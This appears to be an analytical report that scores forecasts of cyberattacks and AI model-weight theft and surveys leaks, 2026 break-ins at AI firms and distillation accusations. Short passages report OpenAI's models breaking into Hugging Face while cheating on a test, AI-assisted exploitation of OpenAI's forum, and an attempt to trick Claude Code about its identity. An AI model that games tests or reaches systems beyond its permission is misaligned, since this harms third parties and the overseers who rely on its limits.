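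The two users who wrote that question posted a companion to it on the same day in May 2023. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) covered disasters caused by AI cyberattacks over the same period. It got a 1% forecast and also closed as "No". Forecasters on another site gave an 11% chance in Good Judgment Open's *Will the US publicly accuse Iran of committing an act of cyberwar* (2025), which closed as "No" too.

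Forecasting crowds sometimes expect an attack. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Iran be impacted by a cyberattack targeting critical infrastructure* (2024), the crowd gave an 80% chance of an attack, and one happened within six months. The criteria were very easy to meet, because any reputable report of an attack on Iranian infrastructure counted. A few months before the question opened, hackers had disrupted about 70% of Iran's fuel stations.

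The most awkward case is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur* (2024). The question covered attacks with physical effects on energy or transport in a NATO country before 2026, and the crowd put the probability at 4%. Three days before the deadline, hackers ruined control equipment at wind and solar farms in Poland, a NATO member. The question listed damaged equipment as a physical effect, and McDonnell (2026), in *Europe should brace for Russian energy attacks, ex-CIA analyst says*, describes the attacks as Russian. The answer looks like yes under the question's wording, but the site had still not ruled on it in February 2026.

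| Question | Final forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: Russian attack on US infrastructure before 2023 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Metaculus: $10 million theft by AI cyberattack before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| dschwarz and will_aldred: $1 billion AI-caused disaster before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: attack on Iranian infrastructure | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
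| Good Judgment Open: US accuses Iran of cyberwar | 11% | No | 0.0121 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: AI-enabled attack on the G20 | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: Russian attack with physical effects in NATO | 4% | Disputed | 0.0016 or 0.92 |

If the Polish attacks don't count, the seven forecasts have an average score of 0.008, which is excellent. If they do count, a single question raises the average to 0.14, more than seventeen times worse.

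Always answering "no" would also have scored well on a larger set of questions. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes an 18-month contest on Metaculus in which 30 of the 31 yes-or-no questions resolved as "No". The crowd was on the right side of 50% for 28 of the 31, while someone who had answered "no" to everything would have got 30 right. The single "Yes" was about a Russian disinformation campaign, not a hack.

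The tournament used a different score, in which a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 1. The crowd averaged 0.43, well above the usual 0.29 on Metaculus. But someone who forecast 10% on each of those 31 questions would have scored about 0.75 by the same formula. The crowd was accurate because big cyber events were rare, and it would have done better by giving them lower probabilities.

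Much of the reason these crowds' figures are so much lower than the surveys' is the time allowed. If we treat Pew's 61% as a probability, it equals about 8% a year over eleven years. The 20% in January 2026 covered less than six months, so it equals about 38% a year, though for a much smaller event. The surveys were therefore not necessarily gloomier than the forecasting sites, and the two can't be compared directly because their questions differed.

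### Stricter and looser readings

Seven of the fifteen marks depend on a disputed reading. Under a strict reading, the four undecidable warnings count as false alarms, as the two late ones already do. Under a loose reading, all six come true. Shamoon fulfills Gartner's 2010 warning, NotPetya fulfills Pew's, and a night without heating in Lviv fulfills Gartner's 2021 warning. The ransomware attacks on the city governments of Atlanta in March 2018 and Baltimore in May 2019 fulfill Black Hat's two forecasts, and the wave of wiper malware fulfills Courtney and Wilson's.

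The seventh disputed mark is Alperovitch's. His forecast was wrong if the failed attempt on Ukraine's power grid in April 2022 counts as an attack. The other two deflationary forecasts still count as correct unless we accept Cattler and Black's view that hacking was Russia's biggest military success in the first weeks of the war.

| Reading | Alarmist forecasts right | Deflationary forecasts right |
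|---|---|---|
| Marks as given, without undecidable cases | 1 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Strict | 1 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Loose | 7 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Strict, without Ukraine | 0 of 8 | None made |
| Loose, without Ukraine | 5 of 8 | None made |

The two records do not support the claim that alarmists did much worse than sceptics. Under the loose reading, alarmists score 58% and sceptics 67%, but the sceptical side has only three forecasts, too few for that difference to mean anything. The comparison also depends entirely on Ukraine, because no sceptic in the table made a dated forecast about anything else.

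A narrower conclusion still holds. The five forecasts that fail under every reading include all those that predicted a very large and specific effect, such as a day without the internet, $50 billion in losses or a whole country's infrastructure down. The Slammer worm of January 2003 doesn't fulfil IDC's forecast, because one of IDC's own analysts said in Datamation's *Dangerous mix increased threat less security spending* that Slammer was nothing compared with what the firm expected that year. The gap in the espionage record also remains under every reading.

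The wording of a question can decide its result even when nobody disputes the facts. Metaculus' *How many cyberattacks on Ukrainian infrastructure will be conducted by Russian-based hackers* (2022) covered March to May 2022. Its official answer was zero, even though the attack on Ukrtelecom, the national internet provider, happened in those months.

### Why the counts are only a rough guide

The fifteen forecasts are those that people still quote or that search engines can find, and spectacular failures are easier to find than successes that drew little attention. Some of the most useful warnings may never have been public. For example, we know that antivirus companies warned the makers of M.E.Doc only because NotPetya followed.

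Sceptical forecasts are also missing from the table because they rarely include dates. In December 2002, the same month as IDC's forecast, *Assessing the Risks of Cyber Terrorism, Cyber War and Other Cyber Threats* (Lewis, 2002) questioned whether hackers were likely to paralyse nations. It gave no end date, so Lewis's only row is the alarmist forecast he made twenty years later, which failed. In 2022 Bill Woodcock, who runs an organisation that supports internet infrastructure, told Communications of the ACM that the United States was not at risk of a severe Russian cyberattack while it supported Ukraine. His forecast had no end date either.

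News coverage also skews which outcomes get recorded. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* notes that reporting on the 2026 conflict with Iran has favoured the most disruptive or high-profile hacks, and that one of the groups involved has a history of exaggerating its attacks. Quiet intrusions get less attention, so a scorer is more likely to find an event that matches a forecast of disruption than one that matches a forecast of spying.

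The rows are not independent. Seven concern one war, and the other eight come from four organisations, three of which appear more than once. Three correct forecasts out of three is also weak evidence of skill, since someone guessing by coin toss would get all three right one time in eight.

Some forecasters gained or lost marks because of what defenders did. The April 2022 attack on Ukraine's grid would have caused the largest power cut ever due to hackers if it had succeeded, according to GZERO Media's *Why hasn't Ukraine suffered a debilitating Russian cyberattack?* If defenders had found the malware a day too late, Alperovitch's forecast would have been a miss, and Lewis's would have looked much closer to the truth.

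A question can also resolve "no" because the event comes after the deadline. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance that this would happen before 2025, and it did not. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. On a related question in 2024, the forecasters had already given a 95% chance that it would happen before 2033.

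Measuring how often cyber forecasts come true would require a complete list of forecasts, or a random sample of them, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. The White Hat tournament comes closest because its organisers fixed the questions in advance, but Brooks and colleagues could not resolve six of their 43 questions, some because security companies had stopped publishing the figures. Officials' warnings are harder to score when they have no date. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, warned without giving a date that a state could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent inside a food or water system.

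## What do warnings of model weight theft predict?

Some warnings about model weights are claims that a capable attacker could take the weights now. Others are conditional claims that once a model is valuable enough, a powerful state will try to take it and will probably succeed. Only a few are forecasts of a theft by a certain date, and of the six discussed below, just one has reached its deadline.

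Each kind of claim needs its own test. Outside specialists can check a claim of vulnerability today by inspecting a company's defences or trying to break in, even if no state ever attacks. A conditional claim can't be tested until its condition is met, just as the forecasts about Russian hacking couldn't be tested until Russia invaded Ukraine. A dated forecast can be tested when its deadline passes.

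### Claims of vulnerability

The most influential claim that model weights are vulnerable comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing them. Using published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to get at the weights. These fall into nine groups and include stealing passwords, bribing employees and breaking into buildings. RAND included most of the methods because someone had already used them against a real system, and a few because experts said the methods were in secret use or likely to emerge.

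The experts then rated how feasible each method was for five levels of attacker. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, summarises the levels like this:

| Level | Typical attacker | Budget | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| 3 | Major criminal gangs, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months |
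| 4 | Intelligence agencies on a standard operation | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

Each of the five security levels corresponds to one of the five attacker levels, so a company at security level three can hold off a level-three attacker. The term "state hackers" covers two of the attacker levels. A standard operation has about 100 people, and states run more than 100 of these a year worldwide. A top-priority operation has about 1,000 people and 100 times the budget, and even the most advanced states seldom attempt one.

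RAND's feasibility ratings are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security. RAND also counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. The ratings are therefore not estimates of the chance that a state will steal an AI company's weights, and a company with better defences should be harder to rob than they suggest.

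The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, which is a weakness here because the warnings are mainly about states. RAND thought its assessment might be too low. Many of the national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that, though it is consistent with the long delays before anyone discovered SolarWinds and the two Typhoon campaigns.

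Almost everyone RAND consulted worried about insiders. An employee with legitimate access has already passed many of the defences that stop a hacker abroad, and a foreign government can bribe or threaten an employee, or plant one.

### Company security since 2024

Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level two in December 2024, mainly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at these companies worked with the weights. He thought Google might be at level three. The security reviews that the *Financial Times* described in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. If both assessments are right, the two companies have moved up about one level in two years. But Dean judged from outside, so the comparison is rough.

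Other developers may be further behind. Bengio and colleagues found that some had promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others had made no public promise about security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it will adopt measures based on RAND's advice only "if and when" its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks.

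In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing safeguards, called ASL-3, which include protections against theft. It also recommends security at roughly RAND's level four for any developer whose models could replace scarce experts in making new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone.

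By April, Anthropic had also chosen and started two "moonshot" research projects on stronger security, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). In a version of the roadmap with goals dated 5 May, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks, which cut sensitive systems off from outside connections, would be feasible within one to two years.

The Transformer article *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model, tightened security controls and paused some internal use because the model might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. The article also described lapses at several AI organisations, including badly configured tests and a flaw that companies left open for months after researchers reported it. None of these lapses exposed any weights, so they are only indirect evidence about how well the companies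 guard their weights.

Even among people who think the companies are vulnerable, opinions differ on how easily they could secure their weights. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, called this one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it needs no new science. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic was more pessimistic. Transformer quotes him as saying that the "extreme" measures needed against states "seem incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". Both could be right, since securing weights might need no new science but still require changes that a company won't make.

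Bengio and colleagues think companies could make some security improvements fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but that securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. Private companies also lack the secret intelligence about attackers that governments have.

### Conditional claims

The usual conditional claim runs as follows: if a model becomes strategically decisive, the most capable states will try to steal it, and present defences will not stop them. A prediction of *confirmed* weight theft adds one more step, because the theft must also become public. The probability that all of this happens by a given date is:

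P(confirmed theft) = P(decisive model) × P(attempt) × P(success) × P(theft becomes public)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are 70%, 80%, 60% and 50%. The chance of a theft is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%, and the chance of a confirmed theft is about 17%. Someone can therefore find every step at least as likely as not and still expect no confirmed theft by the deadline. (The formula leaves out thefts of less important models, which would add to the total.)

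It is hard to tell when the condition has been met, because no event like an invasion marks the day a model becomes decisive. One possible marker is Anthropic's threshold for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic would consider it reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. This threshold is much clearer than "decisive", but Anthropic decides whether it has been reached. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one argument for replacing the older policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold reached, since doing so would have triggered burdensome measures or even a pause.

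Whether a state would try to steal model weights depends on what it would gain. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a thief such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. It might make money from a powerful model that the developer had not yet released. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are less than a year behind closed ones, so a thief who steals a closed model that is already released may gain only a few months.

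But a state may want the model for its own use. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might develop, imagines that stealing an advanced American model would speed up China's AI research by nearly 50%. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal the weights only once, because the company would notice and improve its security. This gives China a reason to wait for a stronger model, although the defences may be too strong if it waits too long. So a state that has not yet stolen a model may have no plan to do so, or it may be waiting for a better one.

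A company can meet Dean's standard for security and still lose its weights to a state that keeps trying. Dean counts a company as secure at a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the attacker matched to that level to steal the weights in under two months. If a company that only just met this standard faced twelve independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Real attempts would not be independent, since a company that notices one will usually tighten its defences.

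The last probability depends partly on the law. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for advanced AI that would class the unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If companies had to report such incidents publicly, a theft they knew about would be less likely to stay secret.

### AI 2027's forecast

AI 2027 turns the conditional claim into a dated scenario. In February 2027, China's leaders recognise the importance of Agent-2, the most advanced model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain, and order their spies and hackers to steal it. They use an employee's access to steal the model in under two hours. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House.

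In the scenario, the Chinese state copies the weights of the leading American company's most advanced model by the end of February 2027. Dean's accompanying security forecast gives only "early 2027", for which the end of March is a fair limit. The forecast is not yet due, but its wording should be settled now, given the disputes over older forecasts. A Chinese theft of a lesser model by March would not fulfil it, and a theft of the leading model in 2028 would count as late.

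Several assumptions lie behind the date:

- OpenBrain is at level two in late 2025 and improves to level three during 2026.
- China begins in mid-2026 to merge its AI companies into one national effort, but stays about six months behind.
- Up to 1% of the employees with access to the company's most sensitive information are leaking it to China, whether as spies or under pressure.
- By early 2027 the best model roughly triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms.

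The assumption about security has held up well, judging by the December 2026 reviews. The merger is less certain. In August 2026, Transformer reported that Z.ai and DeepSeek were each launching new models, though the scenario allows a year for the companies to combine. The figure for spies starts at 0.5%, which Dean calls roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, but that comparison rests on a single project from the 1940s.

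The date of the theft is also less certain than it looks. AI 2027 describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than its later ones, and says progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster. It gives no probability for the theft, so the prediction can be marked right or wrong but can't be given a Brier score.

Even if events followed the scenario exactly, secrecy could cause the forecast to be marked *false* in March 2027 and corrected years later. In the scenario, the White House learns of the theft at once, but nothing requires it to tell the public.

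Dean also reports an anonymous poll of security professionals at AI security workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He says the answers showed "strong consensus", which he reads as a sign that current security is far from adequate. Like the Pew percentages, a consensus doesn't show how confident people were. People who attend AI security workshops may also worry about theft more than other security specialists do.

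### Forecasting sites

Only one dated forecast about weights has passed its deadline. In May 2022, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked about OPT-175B, a language model made by Meta. The 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance that a leak or hack would make its weights public by the start of 2023. That did not happen, which gave them a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. But the question covered less than eight months, and a state that stole a model would have little reason to publish it.

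A more relevant question, Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier*, runs until the end of 2029 and covers both thefts and leaks at the leading AI companies. In December 2024 its median forecast was 65%, but from only six people. The question is also much broader than the usual warning, because the thief doesn't have to be a state, the model doesn't have to be advanced, and a leak by a careless employee would count.

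The next deadline is the end of 2026, when the question *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* closes on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. It resolves "Yes" only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses an attack and believes the attacker stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. On 9 May 2026, the market probability of "Yes" was 41%.

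Two automated traders gave estimates far below the market's 41%, at 18% and about 25%. One's stated reason was that an attacker must get in and take the weights, not just code or documents, and the victim must then admit it. If the market closes as "No", its 41% will score 0.17, and the traders' estimates will score 0.03 and 0.06. If it closes as "Yes", the market's estimate will score 0.35, and the traders' will score 0.67 and 0.56.

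The most carefully worded question is Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a*, on whether Russia will be blamed for such a theft by the end of 2029. The model must meet a minimum for training compute, and the company must meet one for revenue. A partly trained model counts if training was at least 70% complete, and so does theft by insiders acting for Russia. Failed attempts don't count, and a government or another authoritative source must name Russia publicly. The question's author argues that Russia has a special motive, because it cannot make its own advanced chips and could use its limited supply to run a stolen model instead of training one. The market stood at 50% in December 2025, but this is almost no evidence of how likely the outcome is, because only three people had traded and markets on the site usually open at 50%.

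| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Due by 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, OPT-175B | Leak or hack makes the weights public | Start of 2023 | 1% | Yes, did not happen |
| Manifold, four companies | One discloses theft of its weights in a cyberattack | End of 2026 | 41% in May 2026 | No |
| AI 2027 | China steals the leading US company's best model | February 2027 | No probability | No |
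| Dean, workshop poll | A state steals a frontier US model | End of 2029 | "Strong consensus" | No |
| Metaculus, any frontier lab | Theft or leak of any model's weights | End of 2029 | 65% in December 2024 | No |
| Manifold, Russia | Public attribution of a theft to a Russian actor | End of 2029 | 50% in December 2025 | No |

The estimates are hard to reconcile. If a theft is equally likely at any time, 65% over five years equals about 19% a year. Manifold's 41% in May 2026 covered less than eight months, which equals about 56% a year, even though its question is narrower. It covers only four companies, excludes accidental leaks and requires the victim to disclose the theft. A real rise in danger between 2024 and 2026 could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of a threefold increase. It's more likely that at least one of these small groups was badly wrong.

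None of these figures deserves much confidence. The first two dated tests, Manifold's and AI 2027's, will also be weak. If the answer to both is "No", the weights may be safe, a thief may be waiting, or a theft may have gone undiscovered.

### Who issues the warnings

Some people who warn about weight theft would profit if companies took their advice. Dan Lahav, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, co-founded Irregular, a company that tests security for AI developers and governments. He and others at Irregular also worked on the 2026 agenda *AI Security Priorities*, which discloses that the company "may benefit financially" from its recommendations. RAND gave that disclosure to the agenda's independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

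The agenda's ranking came from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as most important. Irregular does not sell deterrence, so its commercial interest does not easily explain that choice. That interest would better explain the item ranked second for cost-effectiveness, which was standards for the kind of security testing Irregular sells.

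RAND is a nonprofit and paid for the 2024 study with gifts from supporters. Fourteen of the 32 people it interviewed worked for frontier AI companies. These employees knew the defences best, but they also had an interest in the study's conclusions.

AI companies have reasons both to stress the danger and to play it down. Warning about foreign spies can help them get government protection and intelligence, but admitting that their own defences are weak can frighten customers and investors. Transformer reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors expected a valuation above $2 trillion. Karnofsky's admission is more credible because it could have hurt the company. It was also convenient, because if no company can stop a state from stealing its weights while keeping up with its rivals, Anthropic can't be blamed for not promising to do so.

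Forecasters risk little besides their reputations. Manifold's traders lose only play money if they are wrong, and the workshop poll was anonymous. AI 2027 names its forecasters and predicts a theft in a particular month, which brings them attention now and will make an error easy to see.

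## What has been taken from AI companies so far?

As of 5 December 2026, no developer, government or court has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a closed frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025. Manifold's question closes in less than four weeks, and none of the four companies it covers appears to have announced a theft.

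People have taken many other things from AI companies, including design details, chip secrets and training data. The US government says Chinese companies have also trained their models on answers from American models, which some politicians and journalists call theft.

### Leaked weights

Some weights have leaked. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan without Meta's permission. Meta was already giving the weights to outsiders, so LLaMA was not really a closed model and nobody had to break in to get it.

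Two other leaks come closer to theft. In October 2022 an intruder got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, and the company's image-generating models were soon circulating online. In January 2024 a language model called Miqu appeared on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said Miqu was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

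Somebody copied Mistral's private weights without permission and Mistral admitted it, so the leak meets the literal definition of confirmed weight theft used for scoring. The safety report's finding therefore holds only if theft is defined narrowly, and the NovelAI break-in is even harder to reconcile with that finding. But neither model was at the frontier, and nobody has publicly linked either leak to a state, so the leaks don't fulfil the warnings about state theft.

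All three leaks became public because someone posted the files for others to download. Spies are unlikely to do that, so we can learn little from these cases about how often spies succeed.

### Design details and chip secrets

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public. According to *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024), they did not tell any outside authority either. *The New York Times* broke the story in July 2024 and reported that the executives had believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties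 to a foreign government.

A case at Google has a clearer link to a state. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, copied confidential files in 2022 and 2023. Prosecutors said he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google worked this out only around the start of 2024, more than a year and a half after the first upload.

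A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in April 2026 that this was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. Much of what Ding took concerned the chips that Google designs for AI, and nothing made public suggests that he took weights.

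The hacker and Ding both took know-how, which is much easier to take than weights. Toner notes that an algorithmic secret may fit in a single sentence, but terabytes of weights are too large to paste into a notes program.

State hackers have also broken into the email of at least one big AI company. The safety report mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Microsoft disclosed a breach by Chinese state hackers in July 2023 and another by Russian state hackers in January 2024. The Russian group later reached some of Microsoft's source code. There is no public evidence that either group reached model weights.

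### The break-ins of 2026

In April 2026, Toner told the Senate that hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. She thought much of it could probably help someone train an advanced model.

The Mercor breach also exposed information about Anthropic's models. A group of outsiders used that information to reach a preview of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had opened only to selected companies for testing. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), they made "an educated guess about the model's online location" and used access that one of them had through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group could use Mythos, but there is no public sign that they copied the weights.

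Three researchers at a start-up called Hacktron got into OpenAI's private code while testing its security under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. *The Wall Street Journal* disclosed the test in September 2026. It began on 23 July according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), but a month earlier according to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026).

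The researchers started with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which ran on software called Discourse. Discourse used a free tool to process uploaded images, and a flaw in that tool let an attacker run code by uploading a specially made image. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year before, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write an attack. It worked on their own copy of the forum but failed on OpenAI's, because a safeguard there placed data at random locations in memory. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which found a way around the safeguard by the next day.

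On the forum's server, the researchers found login tokens, strings of characters that prove a user has signed in. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. According to Zhang's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese account of the *Journal*'s story, the researchers used ChatGPT to read files in OpenAI's main code repository. The repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets but no model weights. The researchers suggested a harmless edit to one document as proof of their access, and stopped when they realised they might be looking at sensitive data. OpenAI said its records showed only "limited" reading of private code. It fixed the flaws and paid the researchers $6,500.

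Hacktron's chief technology officer described the team as just three ordinary people with subscriptions to AI coding tools, though they had used a version of Claude reserved for qualified security specialists. Even so, three people at a start-up have far fewer resources than the state hackers in RAND's top two levels, and they reached secrets that a rival company would badly want. The test is strong evidence that OpenAI's code was exposed in the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence that its weights were, because OpenAI kept them elsewhere.

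The test came about two weeks after OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. Zhang reports that OpenAI responded to the two incidents by moving a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work.

Criminals have also stolen from companies that run models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks on one such company, Fireworks. In the second, hackers accessed billing information, datasets and "other AI-related data", which might include weights. Even if hackers took weights, Fireworks isn't a frontier developer, and anyone can download at least some of the models it runs. Other criminals hijack a company's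 paid access to a model and resell it, which doesn't require stealing the weights. Google's analysts call this "LLMjacking", and it has run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day for some victims.

| Incident | Taken or reached | By whom | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Code and image models | Unknown hacker | Yes, but not a frontier model |
| Google, 2022–23 | Chip secrets | Employee | No public sign |
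| LLaMA, 2023 | Models that Meta already shared with researchers | Unknown | Yes, but not a closed model |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Design details | Hacker, probably private | No |
| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | Emails, some source code | Chinese and Russian state hackers | No public sign |
| Mistral, 2024 | Older language model | Customer's employee | Yes, but not a frontier model |
| Mercor, 2026 | Training data | Hackers | No public sign |
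| Claude Mythos preview, 2026 | Use of the model | Outsiders, one with contractor access | No public sign |
| OpenAI code, 2026 | Algorithmic secrets | Hacktron's testers | No |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Billing data, datasets | Criminals | Unclear |

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A company that wants its model to be better at fixing software could send a stronger model 100,000 programming problems, save the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones. The student gains some of the teacher's skill, but it has its own weights, and the teacher's weights never leave the servers they are stored on.

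Google researchers described distillation in 2015. Much of its use is harmless. Toner gives the example of the Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from its larger Gemini models to give customers something faster and cheaper. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and companies generally accept that.

Toner uses the term "adversarial distillation" for a company distilling someone else's model to build a competing product, against the owner's terms of service. The technique is the same as in ordinary distillation, and only the permission and purpose differ. Breaking the terms is a breach of contract. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data in this way might also count as improperly acquiring a trade secret.

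Adversarial distillation is hard to spot because it uses the same technique as legitimate distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported finding it. Anthropic gave the most detailed report, in which it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Toner warns that stricter controls would probably also block some legitimate customers.

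### The accusations against six Chinese companies

The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April 2026. That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI as responsible. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024.

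According to the agencies, the companies hid their requests by spreading them over several cloud providers and using "transfer stations", a grey market of go-betweens that bypass American companies' regional restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. Moonshot is said to have trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into identifying itself as a MiniMax product.

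The agencies say that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a chance of 55% to 80%, so if the advisory follows that practice, the agencies saw a real possibility that Beijing did not know. A government can also know what its companies are doing without ordering it or helping. The agencies therefore accuse six companies of distillation and accuse the Chinese state, at most, of letting them do it.

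Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek's later updates to its models may explain part of the discrepancy, but Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in the period the agencies give. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which is odd in a complaint about restricted capabilities because OpenAI gives that model's weights away. These errors don't undermine the central accusation, since three American developers have independently reported distillation by Chinese companies.

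The agencies also call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, but Toner disagrees. In her view, public information does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She points out that Chinese researchers are innovative. The agencies may have secret evidence, and they wrote five months after she did. But the reason they give is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows only how much the companies wanted the data. Measuring how much the data improved their models would require comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it.

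Their claim about cost is stronger, but only partly convincing. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. However, DeepSeek had said in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so many people who quoted it as the full cost ignored that caveat.

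### Is distillation the predicted theft?

Many people already speak of theft. International Business Times UK ran the headline *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026), and the Senate hearing at which Toner testified was titled "Stealth Stealing".

Distillation could reasonably be counted as fulfilling the warnings about weight theft. People worry about weight theft mainly because the thief would get an expensive model's abilities without paying to develop them. The three agencies say that distillation also makes developing a frontier model much quicker and cheaper. If a rival gets the abilities either way, the distinction between distilling a model and stealing its weights may seem pedantic.

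But a distiller gets much less than a thief. Toner says that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot "steal" a model wholesale. The distiller still needs its own base model, chips and engineers. It can also learn only from models it can query, whereas a thief could take an unreleased one. And the developer can respond during distillation by closing accounts or, as the agencies recommend, by subtly altering its answers to suspicious requests, neither of which it could do to a stolen copy on someone else's computers.

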